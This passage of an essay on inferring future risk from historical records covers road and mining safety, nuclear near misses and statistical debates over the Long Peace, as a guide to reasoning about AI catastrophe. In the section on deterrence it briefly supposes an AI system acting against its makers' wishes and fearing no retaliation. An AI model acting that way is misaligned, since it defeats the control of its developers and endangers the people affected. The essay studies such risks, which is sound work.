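The size of the fall in road deaths also depends on the measure. In the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, deaths per person are 56% below their 1937 peak, a smaller fall than in deaths per mile because Americans now drive much further.

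| Measure | Early figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (FHWA) | 24.08 (1921) | 1.19 (2024) | down 95% |
| Road deaths per 100,000 people (National Safety Council) | 30.8 (1937) | 13.4 (2023) | down 56% |
| Deaths at work per 100,000 workers (CDC, then Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 61 (1913) | 3.3 (2024) | down 95% |
| Preventable deaths at home per 100,000 people (National Safety Council) | 25 (1928) | 31.7 (2024) | up 27% |

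Between 1921 and 1972, the US road death rate per mile driven fell by 82%, but annual road deaths rose from 13,253 to 55,600 because Americans drove so much more. AI use is also growing quickly, so total harm could rise even if each conversation or task becomes safer.

### How people learned from accidents

Pinker's mechanism starts with frequent accidents that society survives. Somebody counts the deaths, investigators identify the causes, and engineers change a design or legislators change a law. A new count then shows whether the change worked. The CDC's history of American coal mining includes all of these steps.

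On 6 December 1907 a mine at Monongah, West Virginia, exploded, killing a reported 362 men and boys. Some unofficial estimates exceeded 500. That year 2,534 people died in soft-coal mines across the country. Explosions killed 911 people, 869 of them in 11 incidents. The public outcry after Monongah led Congress to create the US Bureau of Mines in 1910.

Methane, which seeps out of coal, and dry coal dust in the air caused explosions in coal mines. A spark can ignite either one. Mine operators began to use explosives and electrical equipment that do not set off methane. They also improved ventilation and spread rock dust over the coal dust to keep it from burning. Explosions killed an average of 477 miners a year between 1906 and 1910, and fewer than three a year between 1991 and 1995. The number of miners fell by almost two-thirds over the century, which explains only a small part of that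 decline.

Congress acted again in 1969, giving federal inspectors more power and setting compulsory standards for every mine. The death rate in coal mining for 1971–1975 was about half that for 1966–1970. CDC cautions that the data only sometimes make it possible to link a decline to a particular measure. New machinery also brought new kinds of fatal accident.

Mining accidents were easier to learn from because investigators had repeated chances to find the same cause, with eleven large explosions in one year. It also helped that Monongah, terrible as it was, left thousands of other mines whose owners could apply the lesson.

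In aviation, people can learn from fewer accidents because each one provides so much information. Investigators study the flight recorders and wreckage after every crash, and pilots report near misses. This is encouraging for a technology with few accidents, but it depends on recorders surviving the crash and airlines letting outsiders examine them.

### Did cars become safer on their own?

In a passage of *Enlightenment Now* that DBx (2019) reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek, Pinker credits "unsung efforts" with cutting deaths from injuries and remarks that the inventor of the highway guard rail never got a Nobel Prize. Anyone who cites only the fall in deaths leaves out this part of his argument.

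Seat belts show that a known remedy can spread slowly. A study at the US transport department's Transportation Systems Center examined why they spread so little between 1949 and 1956. It considered buyers' misconceptions, the lack of a standard, car companies' attitudes and the industry's common belief that "safety doesn't sell". Federal rules did not require belts in new cars until 1968.

Ralph Nader, a lawyer, is the campaigner most closely associated with the change. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, he blamed car design for many deaths that the industry preferred to blame on drivers. According to The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety*, the book prompted Congress to act despite loud objections from carmakers. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and cars built from 1968 onwards had to meet federal safety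 standards.

Courts added to the pressure. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled that a manufacturer has a duty to design cars with foreseeable collisions in mind. The case concerned a Chevrolet Corvair, the model Nader had attacked in his first chapter.

It is much harder to establish how many lives the 1966 law saved. The title page of *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Nader founded, gives a figure of 4.2 million American lives spared since 1966. The FHWA series yields almost exactly that number for 1967 to 2019 if one assumes that the death rate would have stayed at its 1966 level. That assumption is implausible, because the rate had already fallen by 77% in the 45 years before 1966, compared with 80% in the 45 years after. A fair estimate needs to account for what would have happened had Congress not passed the law.

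In a book on traffic safety (Science Serving Society), Leonard Evans found no drop in the American traffic death rate that he could trace to the 1966 law. The one sharp dip, in 1974, followed the 1973 oil embargo, when speed limits came down and people drove more slowly.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people who feel safer in their cars drive less carefully. He used the pattern of deaths before 1966 to predict how many people would have died without the new safety standards, and concluded that about as many had died with them. In his view, occupants were more likely to survive a crash, but more crashes and pedestrian deaths cancelled the gain.

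Critics replied that Peltzman's failure to find that safety standards reduced road deaths depended heavily on how he built his prediction. In 1984, John Graham and Steven Garber found that other plausible versions of his model showed the standards saving lives. Graham and Robert Crandall then found signs that drivers did compensate by driving less carefully, but not enough to cancel the benefit. Peltzman's result is also weak evidence that the standards did nothing, because national death rates respond to the economy, the weather, the age of drivers and much else.

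The earlier steady fall in the death rate suggests that the law deserves less credit than Nader's organisation gives it. But the fall had stopped by the early 1960s, and the rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, while annual deaths rose by 40%. Nobody can be sure that the decline would have resumed without new measures. The law probably saved many lives, though far fewer than 4.2 million.

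Even if Peltzman were entirely right about the federal standards, that would not show that cars became safer on their own. Before 1966, public authorities built better roads, put up traffic signals and licensed drivers, and in 1974 the government lowered speed limits. The dispute is about which interventions worked, and neither side gives much support to an optimist who expects AI to become safer without any.

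### Where progress stopped or reversed

The death rate per mile on American roads rose by 28% between 2014 and 2021 and did not fall most of the way back until 2025. The rate of deaths at work was the same in 2024 as in 2013, at 3.3 per 100,000. Pedestrian deaths in the United States have risen since about 2009, and researchers still disagree about how much of the rise comes from larger vehicles, mobile phones and badly designed roads.

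Cyclists have fared poorly too, with deaths rising 4% to 1,148 in 2025, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. He also reports that NHTSA has delayed by two years the deadline for fitting automatic emergency braking to new cars and other light vehicles. The agency estimates that the rule would prevent 362 deaths once fully in force. The process that made roads safer continues, but its pace depends on officials' decisions.

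Drug overdoses are a more serious problem for the optimists. These deaths are frequent, officials count them, and the cause is usually known. Yet Garnett and colleagues found that the rate rose from 3.0 to 21.6 per 100,000 between 1979 and 2019. Many of the drugs came from illegal suppliers, whom safety regulators do not control. Counting deaths and knowing their cause does not reduce them unless somebody also has the power and the will to change the product or the way people use it.

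### Which harms this record covers

The accident record supports confidence about harms that are frequent, limited in size and visible, if someone can act on them. About 107 people a day died on American roads in 2024, so NHTSA can publish new estimates every quarter and notice a rise in deaths within months. Some AI harms would probably be similar. If a medical chatbot recommended wrong doses, for example, doctors would see patients fall ill, investigators could trace the advice, and the developer could correct the system and check whether the errors stopped.

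Accident counts miss harms that take decades to appear, such as damage from lead in petrol. They are also a poor guide to risk when there have been only a few trials, as with the Space Shuttle. Most importantly, people can learn only from accidents that leave survivors, so falling death rates on roads and in factories are not evidence about how likely AI is to kill a large share of humanity.

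## Eight decades without nuclear war

The history of nuclear weapons is the closest thing to a track record for harm on that scale. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The 81 years from then to August 2026 are a zero-event record, meaning a period or number of trials in which the feared event never happened.

Inductive optimists can fairly cite the absence of nuclear war since 1945, because people have feared one for as long as the weapons have existed. But this record is harder to interpret than the accident statistics. Road engineers could watch the death rate fall and ask which measures came before the fall. Researchers who study nuclear war have only 81 years without one, and the record would look the same whether the risk had been tiny all along or had been considerable and people had been lucky.

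### The largest risk that fits the record

Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

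For 81 years the solution is about 3.6% a year.

The rule of three, applied earlier to Bostrom's urn, is a shortcut for this calculation. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 81 years that gives 3.7%, close to the exact answer.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. After performing an operation 50 times without a death, a surgeon cannot rule out a death rate of 6%.

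The 3.6% bound is the yearly risk above which the record would be surprising, not an estimate of the actual risk. The table gives the chance of 81 years without nuclear war at several yearly risks, and what each risk would imply for the next century.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
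| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Eight decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, because such a record was nearly 60 times more likely if the risk was 0.1%. The record is much weaker evidence for 0.1% over 1%, since it was only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Someone who thought in 1945 that these two risks were equally likely should now give 0.1% about a two-thirds chance and 1% about one-third. The difference matters because a nuclear war in the next century is unlikely at 0.1% a year but more likely than not at 1%. It would take about 330 years in total without nuclear war to favour 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one.

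The calculation also doesn't account for how bad the war would be. In 81 years, no state has used even one small nuclear weapon and no nuclear war has killed a billion people, so the upper bound is 3.6% for both. The second event must be less likely than the first, but the calculation doesn't give the difference. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) calls both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain, and denies that such a war would threaten humanity's existence. If that is right, the absence of nuclear war is only indirect evidence about the AI catastrophes that worry people most.

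### Laplace's rule and the choice of a starting point

Estimating *p*, as well as bounding it, requires a prior, which is a belief about *p* held before looking at the record. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the simplest prior when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally believable, which is called a uniform prior.

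Under this prior, if an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. With no nuclear wars in 81 years, the chance of one next year is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

Under the same prior, the chance that the next *m* years will also be free of nuclear war is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the next hundred years that is 82/182, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one war. A constant risk of 1.2% a year would give about 70%. Laplace's figure is lower because each further year of peace would reduce the estimated risk for later years.

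A uniform prior is a strange place to start, though, because someone who held it in August 1945 would have given even odds of another nuclear war within a year. This pessimism still affects the estimate after eighty-one years of data, as a comparison with two other priors shows. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use when they want to assume little, puts more weight than the uniform prior on values near 0 and 1. The last prior in the table gives equal weight to each factor of ten between yearly risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

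| Prior | Chance of nuclear war next year | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1.2% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 33% |
| Equal weight to each factor of ten | 0.2% | 12% |

All three start from the same 81 years, and one could defend any of them as assuming little. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. It recommends building the prior from everything one knows about the subject, which for nuclear war means knowledge of how wars start.

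The paper also warns that a 95% upper bound, chosen to be cautious, can mislead when people use it in further calculations. If a planner took 3.6% as the yearly risk, the chance of nuclear war within a century would come out at more than 97%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule of three because combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Optimists can reasonably object when someone presents the bound as a forecast.

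### Why the years are not alike

The calculations so far assume that the chance of nuclear war was the same in each of the 81 years since 1945. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, explain why the simple historical frequency is a poor guide. They count one nuclear war, the Second World War, in the 72 years up to their paper, which suggests an annual rate of 1 in 72. But the United States was then the only country with the bomb and did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, a situation that is unlikely to return. The danger also rises and falls with relations between states, and several incidents might have ended in nuclear war. They add that people can look back on such a record only if they have survived.

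If the risk of nuclear war had been 30% in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.1% in each of the other 80 years, the chance of no nuclear war over the whole period would have been about 65%. That is higher than if the risk had been a steady 1% a year. The average risk would have been about 0.5% a year, but no actual year would have had that risk. Forecasting next year's risk would mainly require knowing whether another such crisis was coming.

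Nuclear specialists think the risk does vary this much. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 of them. The median specialist said that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The median specialist also thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was 25% likely by 2030, and said it would more than double the risk.

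The years may not be independent either. Baum and colleagues think that a norm against using nuclear weapons has helped to prevent their use. If every year of restraint strengthens that norm, the risk falls over time, and the calculations above overestimate it. But a long period without nuclear war could also make governments careless, as fewer people remember 1945 or 1962. The 81 years without nuclear war are consistent with both possibilities.

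### Three close calls

Several incidents in which people may have come close to using nuclear weapons seem more informative than a count of the years without nuclear war. The most famous happened on or around 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and its officers were not sure whether war had begun.

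According to some accounts, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit the launch. But the submarine's communications officer said in an interview that although Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, they never came close to launching the torpedo intentionally. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that the Soviet Union had authorised all four submarines on the mission to launch without further orders. Baum and colleagues found that sources conflict on whether it had. If the communications officer was right, the main danger aboard was an accident with the torpedo, and Arkhipov's reputation for preventing a nuclear war is exaggerated.

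On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a missile on its way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed it was a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. The satellite had actually detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar picked up a scientific rocket off the northern coast of Norway. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar operators. The rocket's flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile that could blind Russian radar with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the suitcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Satellites, which had caused the false alarm in 1983, helped to end this one by detecting no further launches.

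In 1983 much depended on one man's judgement, while in 1995 the Russians had reason to wait because of a separate set of instruments. Both count as near misses, but they support quite different predictions about what would happen if the same alarm sounded again.

### What a list of near misses adds

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), published by the London research institute Chatham House, is the best-known list of such incidents. It describes 13 cases between 1962 and 2002, drawing on declassified documents, testimony and interviews. It concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the Second World War. In one, a bear climbing into a military site in Minnesota triggered an intruder alarm that sent nuclear-armed aircraft in Wisconsin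 towards the runway. Bennett counts 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered doing so, and 13 close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation.

The totals differ because there is no agreed definition of a near miss, as a Chatham House (2022) paper acknowledges. The lists are also incomplete. Baum and colleagues expect they found a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is relatively open about its history. Lewis and colleagues warn that the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea does not show that none occurred.

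Counting more incidents barely changes the upper bound on the yearly risk. If the Chatham House list were complete for all 81 years, there would have been 13 incidents, or about one every six years. None led to nuclear use, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that such an incident does so is about 21%, and the bound on the yearly risk is about 3.3%. The longer list has 59 incidents that did not lead to nuclear use. With these, the bound per incident drops to about 5%, but the incidents happened more than four times as often, so the yearly bound is 3.6%. A longer list raises the frequency of incidents and lowers the bound per incident by nearly the same factor. It shows that things go wrong more often, but also that people have stopped more of them in time.

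Near misses therefore change the estimate only if someone can judge how close each one came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues decline to make that judgment because historians disagree, though in the same paper they write that the 1995 incident "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons".

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge of the weapons were, with rare exceptions, responsible and careful, that the world did not depend on luck, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. If he is right, the incidents are mostly examples of safeguards working. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly argues that countries have avoided nuclear use through countless crises and even wars involving nuclear-armed states, and that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably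 in 1962.

Several of the false alarms support Tertrais's argument. In November 1979 a technician at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, loaded a training tape simulating an attack into a live computer. American missile crews went on high alert. But radar and satellites showed no sign of an attack, and officers ended the emergency conference after six minutes. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip repeatedly triggered alerts, and officers again checked them against other warning systems. These alarms would probably have ended harmlessly no matter who was on duty.

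His reading fits other cases less well. When an American bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two nuclear bombs fell to the ground, and five of the six failsafe devices on one of them failed. The sixth did its job, but few engineers would take comfort from a safety system in which five parts out of six had failed. (An explosion there would have been an accident, and it is uncertain whether it would have led to war.)

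Lewis and colleagues can also accept that Petrov was careful and still call the outcome lucky, because a less sceptical officer might have been on duty. A list of incidents cannot show how many of his colleagues would have done the same, because it records only what happened. I think false alarms are real evidence of safety when officers checked them against other instruments, but much weaker evidence when the outcome depended on one person's temperament.

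One way to use near misses in an estimate is to split the path to war into steps. Baum and colleagues describe a model that Martin Hellman published in 2008, for a war between Russia and the United States that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. He multiplied four numbers:

1. the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, which he put at 0.06
2. the chance that such an event becomes a crisis, which he put at one in three
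3. the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, somewhere between 10% and 50%
4. the chance that this use escalates into full-scale nuclear war, also between 10% and 50%

The product lies between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range. The first two numbers are based on only three historical events, one of which became a crisis. The last two have no historical record behind them. Eight decades without nuclear war do little to narrow the range, because that outcome would be only about one and a half times more likely at the low end than at the high end. The model is still useful because it identifies what people disagree about, and because governments can try to reduce each number separately.

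### What experts and forecasters estimate

Williams and colleagues asked participants how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among specialists, 1% among superforecasters, and 10% among the 401 members of the public who answered.

Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. The study also collected earlier surveys, which asked about different events. Converting their answers to yearly rates makes them roughly comparable.

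| Survey | Event | Median forecast | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10% by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.2% |
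| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

At the rate implied by the 2005 survey, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear attack would be only about 17%, so that forecast looks too high even for the past. The ten years it covered also passed without an attack. The other rates fit the record well. The 2024 experts' rate is about five times the superforecasters', but 81 years without an attack is only 1.2 times as likely under the superforecasters' rate as under the experts'.

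These surveys don't independently confirm the statistical estimates. Participants who gave low forecasts pointed out that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so the record influenced their answers. Most participants in the 2024 survey lived in the United States or Western Europe, and few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

The median specialist also thought that adopting all six proposed policies would halve the risk. The policies include a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and regular reviews of safeguards against accidental use. But the median specialist gave the communications network only a 15% chance of adoption.

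Those who gave low forecasts also credited deterrence, the fear that a nuclear attack would bring nuclear retaliation. This mechanism-based induction is a better reason for confidence than counting years, because the threat of retaliation still exists. But Baum and colleagues identify 14 ways nuclear war could begin, and expect deterrence to work best against the three in which a state deliberately escalates. The other 11 involve some kind of mistake. Deterrence is even harder to apply to AI. It may discourage a government from attacking a rival with AI, but it would do little to prevent an accident during development, and a system that acted against its makers' wishes might have no reason to fear retaliation.

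## Whether the peace since 1945 is a trend or a lull

Statisticians have more data on conventional wars than on nuclear ones, because historians have recorded hundreds of conventional wars and estimated the deaths in each. In 1986 the historian John Gaddis called the decades after the Second World War the "Long Peace". He knew that those decades had included devastating wars, but he was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other, despite many provocations and enormous arsenals.

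Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) made the Long Peace part of a larger argument that many kinds of violence have declined. The Long Peace appeals to inductive optimists because it covers the decades in which a few governments could have destroyed civilisation and did not. Taleb, who had earlier told the story of the turkey, thought the peace could easily be a run of luck.

### Why one war can outweigh eighty years

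Harms are heavy-tailed when rare extreme cases account for much of the total. Imagine a region that has one war a year. For 79 years each war kills 10,000 people, and in the eightieth year a war kills 15 million. The first 79 wars account for only 5% of the deaths. A historian writing just before the eightieth war would put the average at 10,000 deaths per war, and a year later she would have to raise it to nearly 200,000. By contrast, a few years of data are enough to find the average for American road deaths, because no single day on the roads will ever kill a million people.

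The computer scientist Aaron Clauset found that the sizes of larger wars fit a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor. He estimated that factor at about 3.4 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. At that rate, out of 100 wars that kill more than 10,000 soldiers, about 30 would kill more than 100,000, about nine more than a million, and two or three more than 10 million. Because size grows faster than frequency falls, the few largest wars cause most of the deaths.

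*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses human height to illustrate how a power law can produce an apparent trend. If Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average of 1.7 metres, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of them would pass long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were getting shorter.

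### Taleb's charge and Pinker's reply

Taleb posted the paper "The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion", and Pinker answered on his website (This View of Life, November 2012). Taleb's main charge was that Pinker had used statistics on one kind of violence to draw conclusions about another. A man with a knife can kill only a few people, while a war with artillery or nuclear weapons can kill millions, so falling murder rates are no evidence about the next great war.

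Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his book treats these kinds of violence separately and has a dozen pages on the heavy tail of war. He called the Long Peace "a fact about the past, not a prognostication of the future", and agreed that nobody can put an upper limit on the damage from a catastrophic war or a lower limit on its probability. He thought it meaningless to ask whether the world is "safer" overall, because war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive.

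He still argued that luck was unlikely to explain the peace. Wars between great powers, and between developed states, had fallen essentially to zero. Conquest of territory had almost vanished. Governments had cut conscription, spent a smaller share of national income on their armed forces, and stopped planning wars against other developed states. Scholars had noticed many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so nobody had invented them afterwards to explain a long run of peace.

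Pinker's case therefore rests on the causes of the Long Peace. If the Long Peace can't be used to forecast even war, it can't be used to forecast the effects of another technology unless the same causes operate there, and less conscription has no obvious counterpart in an AI company. Pinker himself writes in *Enlightenment Wars* that progress does not mean people should stop worrying, because the future depends on what they do now.

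### Tests that found no change

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths among soldiers and civilians. Wars that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average, with very uneven gaps. If these wars arrive at random, once every 93 years on average, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52%, so such a gap is weak evidence that their rate has changed. Cirillo and Taleb found that large conflicts since 1500 fit a process with a constant rate.

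They also estimated how far the historical average understates the danger. A true average must exist because no war can kill more people than are alive, but a record that lacks the largest possible wars will tend to fall short of it. They transformed the death tolls so that this upper limit moved to infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed curve, and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people when scaled to the 2015 world population, the historical average was about 18 million deaths and their estimate of the true average was 37 million.

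They concluded that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change in violence. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a later paper for a Nobel symposium, Cirillo and Taleb called the thesis of a long peace statistically invalid. That is fair criticism of anyone who claims to have proved a decline from death tolls alone. It does not show that war is as likely as ever, because a test can miss a real change.

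One of Taleb's tests would have missed even an extreme decline in war deaths. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb simulated 100,000 histories that began with the Second World War and continued with about 205 conflicts of random size, then fitted a straight line to each. In the real data the line fell by about 156,000 deaths per conflict, well within the range that chance produced in the simulations. But if every conflict after 1945 had killed nobody, the line would have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, and the test would not have distinguished that from chance either.

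*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) provides a better test, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset started from a model by the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars begin at a constant rate and their sizes follow an unchanging power law. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

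He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the year in which each war began but drawing its size at random from the sizes of all 95 wars, so that war sizes had no trend over time. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. By his estimate, the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance by the usual 5% standard. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, reaching that standard would have taken most of a century.

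The 62% is the chance of finding such a peace *anywhere* in the history. The chance is smaller for a period picked in advance. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, 1940–2003 would have contained five or fewer about 10% of the time. Neither figure meets the 5% standard, but the 10% makes the postwar period look much more unusual.

Clauset's figure guards against the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that the Long Peace may be an example. It quotes the nineteenth-century historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who believed that wars were becoming less frequent and marvelled at "nearly forty years" of peace. That peace had just ended with the Crimean War, and the two world wars came in the following century.

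Clauset allows that the process that produces wars may have changed after 1945, but says that any change cannot have been dramatic. His model uses only the dates and sizes of wars, and he told Nautilus that a model with information on who fought, where and why might need fewer years to detect a change. Pinker's list of causes is information of that kind.

### Tests that found a change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used much the same data as Clauset, 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, but reached a different answer. They looked for a change-point, a year after which a different distribution fits the wars better. Clauset had concentrated on large wars, while they modelled wars of all sizes, which gives a test more information. The most likely change-point was 1950.

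The date of the change is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, Cunen and Hjort put it in 1965. Hjort later told Apollon, a research magazine at the University of Oslo, that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between the earlier and later wars was clear.

Fagan, Knight and MacKay (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several changes in the pattern of battle deaths. They also found one at 1950, as well as one at 1910 and weaker signs of changes in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. The change at 1910 was presumably for the worse, as the First World War began four years later. If so, the risk of war can rise as well as fall, and an optimist who accepts the improvement after 1950 has to accept that it could reverse.

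All these tests except Cirillo and Taleb's depend at least partly on the Correlates of War database, which has serious gaps. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that its list of wars between states includes early conflicts only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it shows China at peace until 1884. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which hides part of any later decline.

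One study used a different database, with 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that new wars began much less often after 1950, even when counting only wars of above-median size. Its proposed explanation is the Korean War, in which North Korea tried to conquer the South and American-led forces then tried to conquer the North. Both failed at terrible cost, and on this account the great powers learned to fight limited wars and leave each other's territory alone. This explanation fits the date, but governments could forget the lesson.

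In slides for the Dupuy Institute's *The Decline of Conventional War* (2023), Spagat also questioned the critics' main assumption, objecting that belief in an unchanged distribution requires "super human confidence" in extrapolation. Under Clauset's model, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (about 16.6 million) is 43% per century. Extending his curve puts the chance of a war with 100 million battle deaths at very roughly one in six per century, though no war has come close to that size. Pinker called a war that kills 100 million people "extremely unlikely", and the data cannot show which estimate is right.

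### Wars, deaths or deaths per head

The answer also depends on how researchers measure the size of wars. In a separate study, Spagat and Van Weezel found that wars became smaller from 1950 only when they divided battle deaths by world population. The two conflicts below, with figures from Cirillo and Taleb, show how much this adjustment can matter.

| | An Lushan rebellion, China (755–763) | Second World War |
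|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 13 million | 73 million |
| World population at the time | 240 million | 2.3 billion |
| Share of humanity killed | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Equivalent deaths in the world of 2015 | about 390 million | about 230 million |

By total deaths, the Second World War was more than five times worse. Per head, the Chinese rebellion was worse, so violence seems to have declined. (The estimate for the rebellion is shaky, and Cirillo and Taleb say that the real toll could be ten times smaller.)

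Pinker prefers deaths per head, which measure the risk to a random person alive at the time. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes violence grows in proportion to the number of people. On that assumption, a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. Because the population has grown so fast, this method nearly always shows a decline, even if wars stay the same in absolute terms. Both measures are legitimate, but someone worried about a war that could kill most of humanity needs to know the absolute size of the largest wars and how it compares with the number of people alive.

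Counting wars raises a similar problem. Some researchers divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and 200 states make 19,900, so war would look about 16 times rarer after new countries gained independence, even if the number of wars stayed the same.

Counts of battle deaths leave out civilians and soldiers who die of disease. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed tens of millions of people, but only about 100,000 of them in battle. Better military medicine also lowers the count by saving wounded soldiers. Spagat and colleagues think it is fair to count those saved lives as part of the decline. That is reasonable for measuring how many people war kills, but less so for measuring how willing governments are to start wars.

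### Wars since the tests

The data in these tests stop between 2003 and 2015, so none includes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That war is far above Clauset's threshold for a large war, but by itself it would not end the statistical pattern. If it was the only war between states to pass the threshold from 2004 to 2022, there were six large wars in the 83 years from 1940 to 2022, or about one every 14 years, which is still much less often than before 1940.

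Russia's invasion of Ukraine weakens Pinker's explanations for the decline of war more than it weakens the statistics. In 2012 he gave a Russian invasion of Europe, by which he probably meant Western Europe, as an example of something that had become less likely, and he said that conquest of territory had all but vanished. Lithuania and Sweden have since brought back conscription.

### Whom the uncertainty favours

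In an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that the mathematics of power laws "is of little help in calibrating the risk" of extreme events. He argued that estimation is impossible because the few data points at the far end of the distribution are scattered and stray from the smooth curve. All anyone knows, he wrote, is that very bad things can happen.

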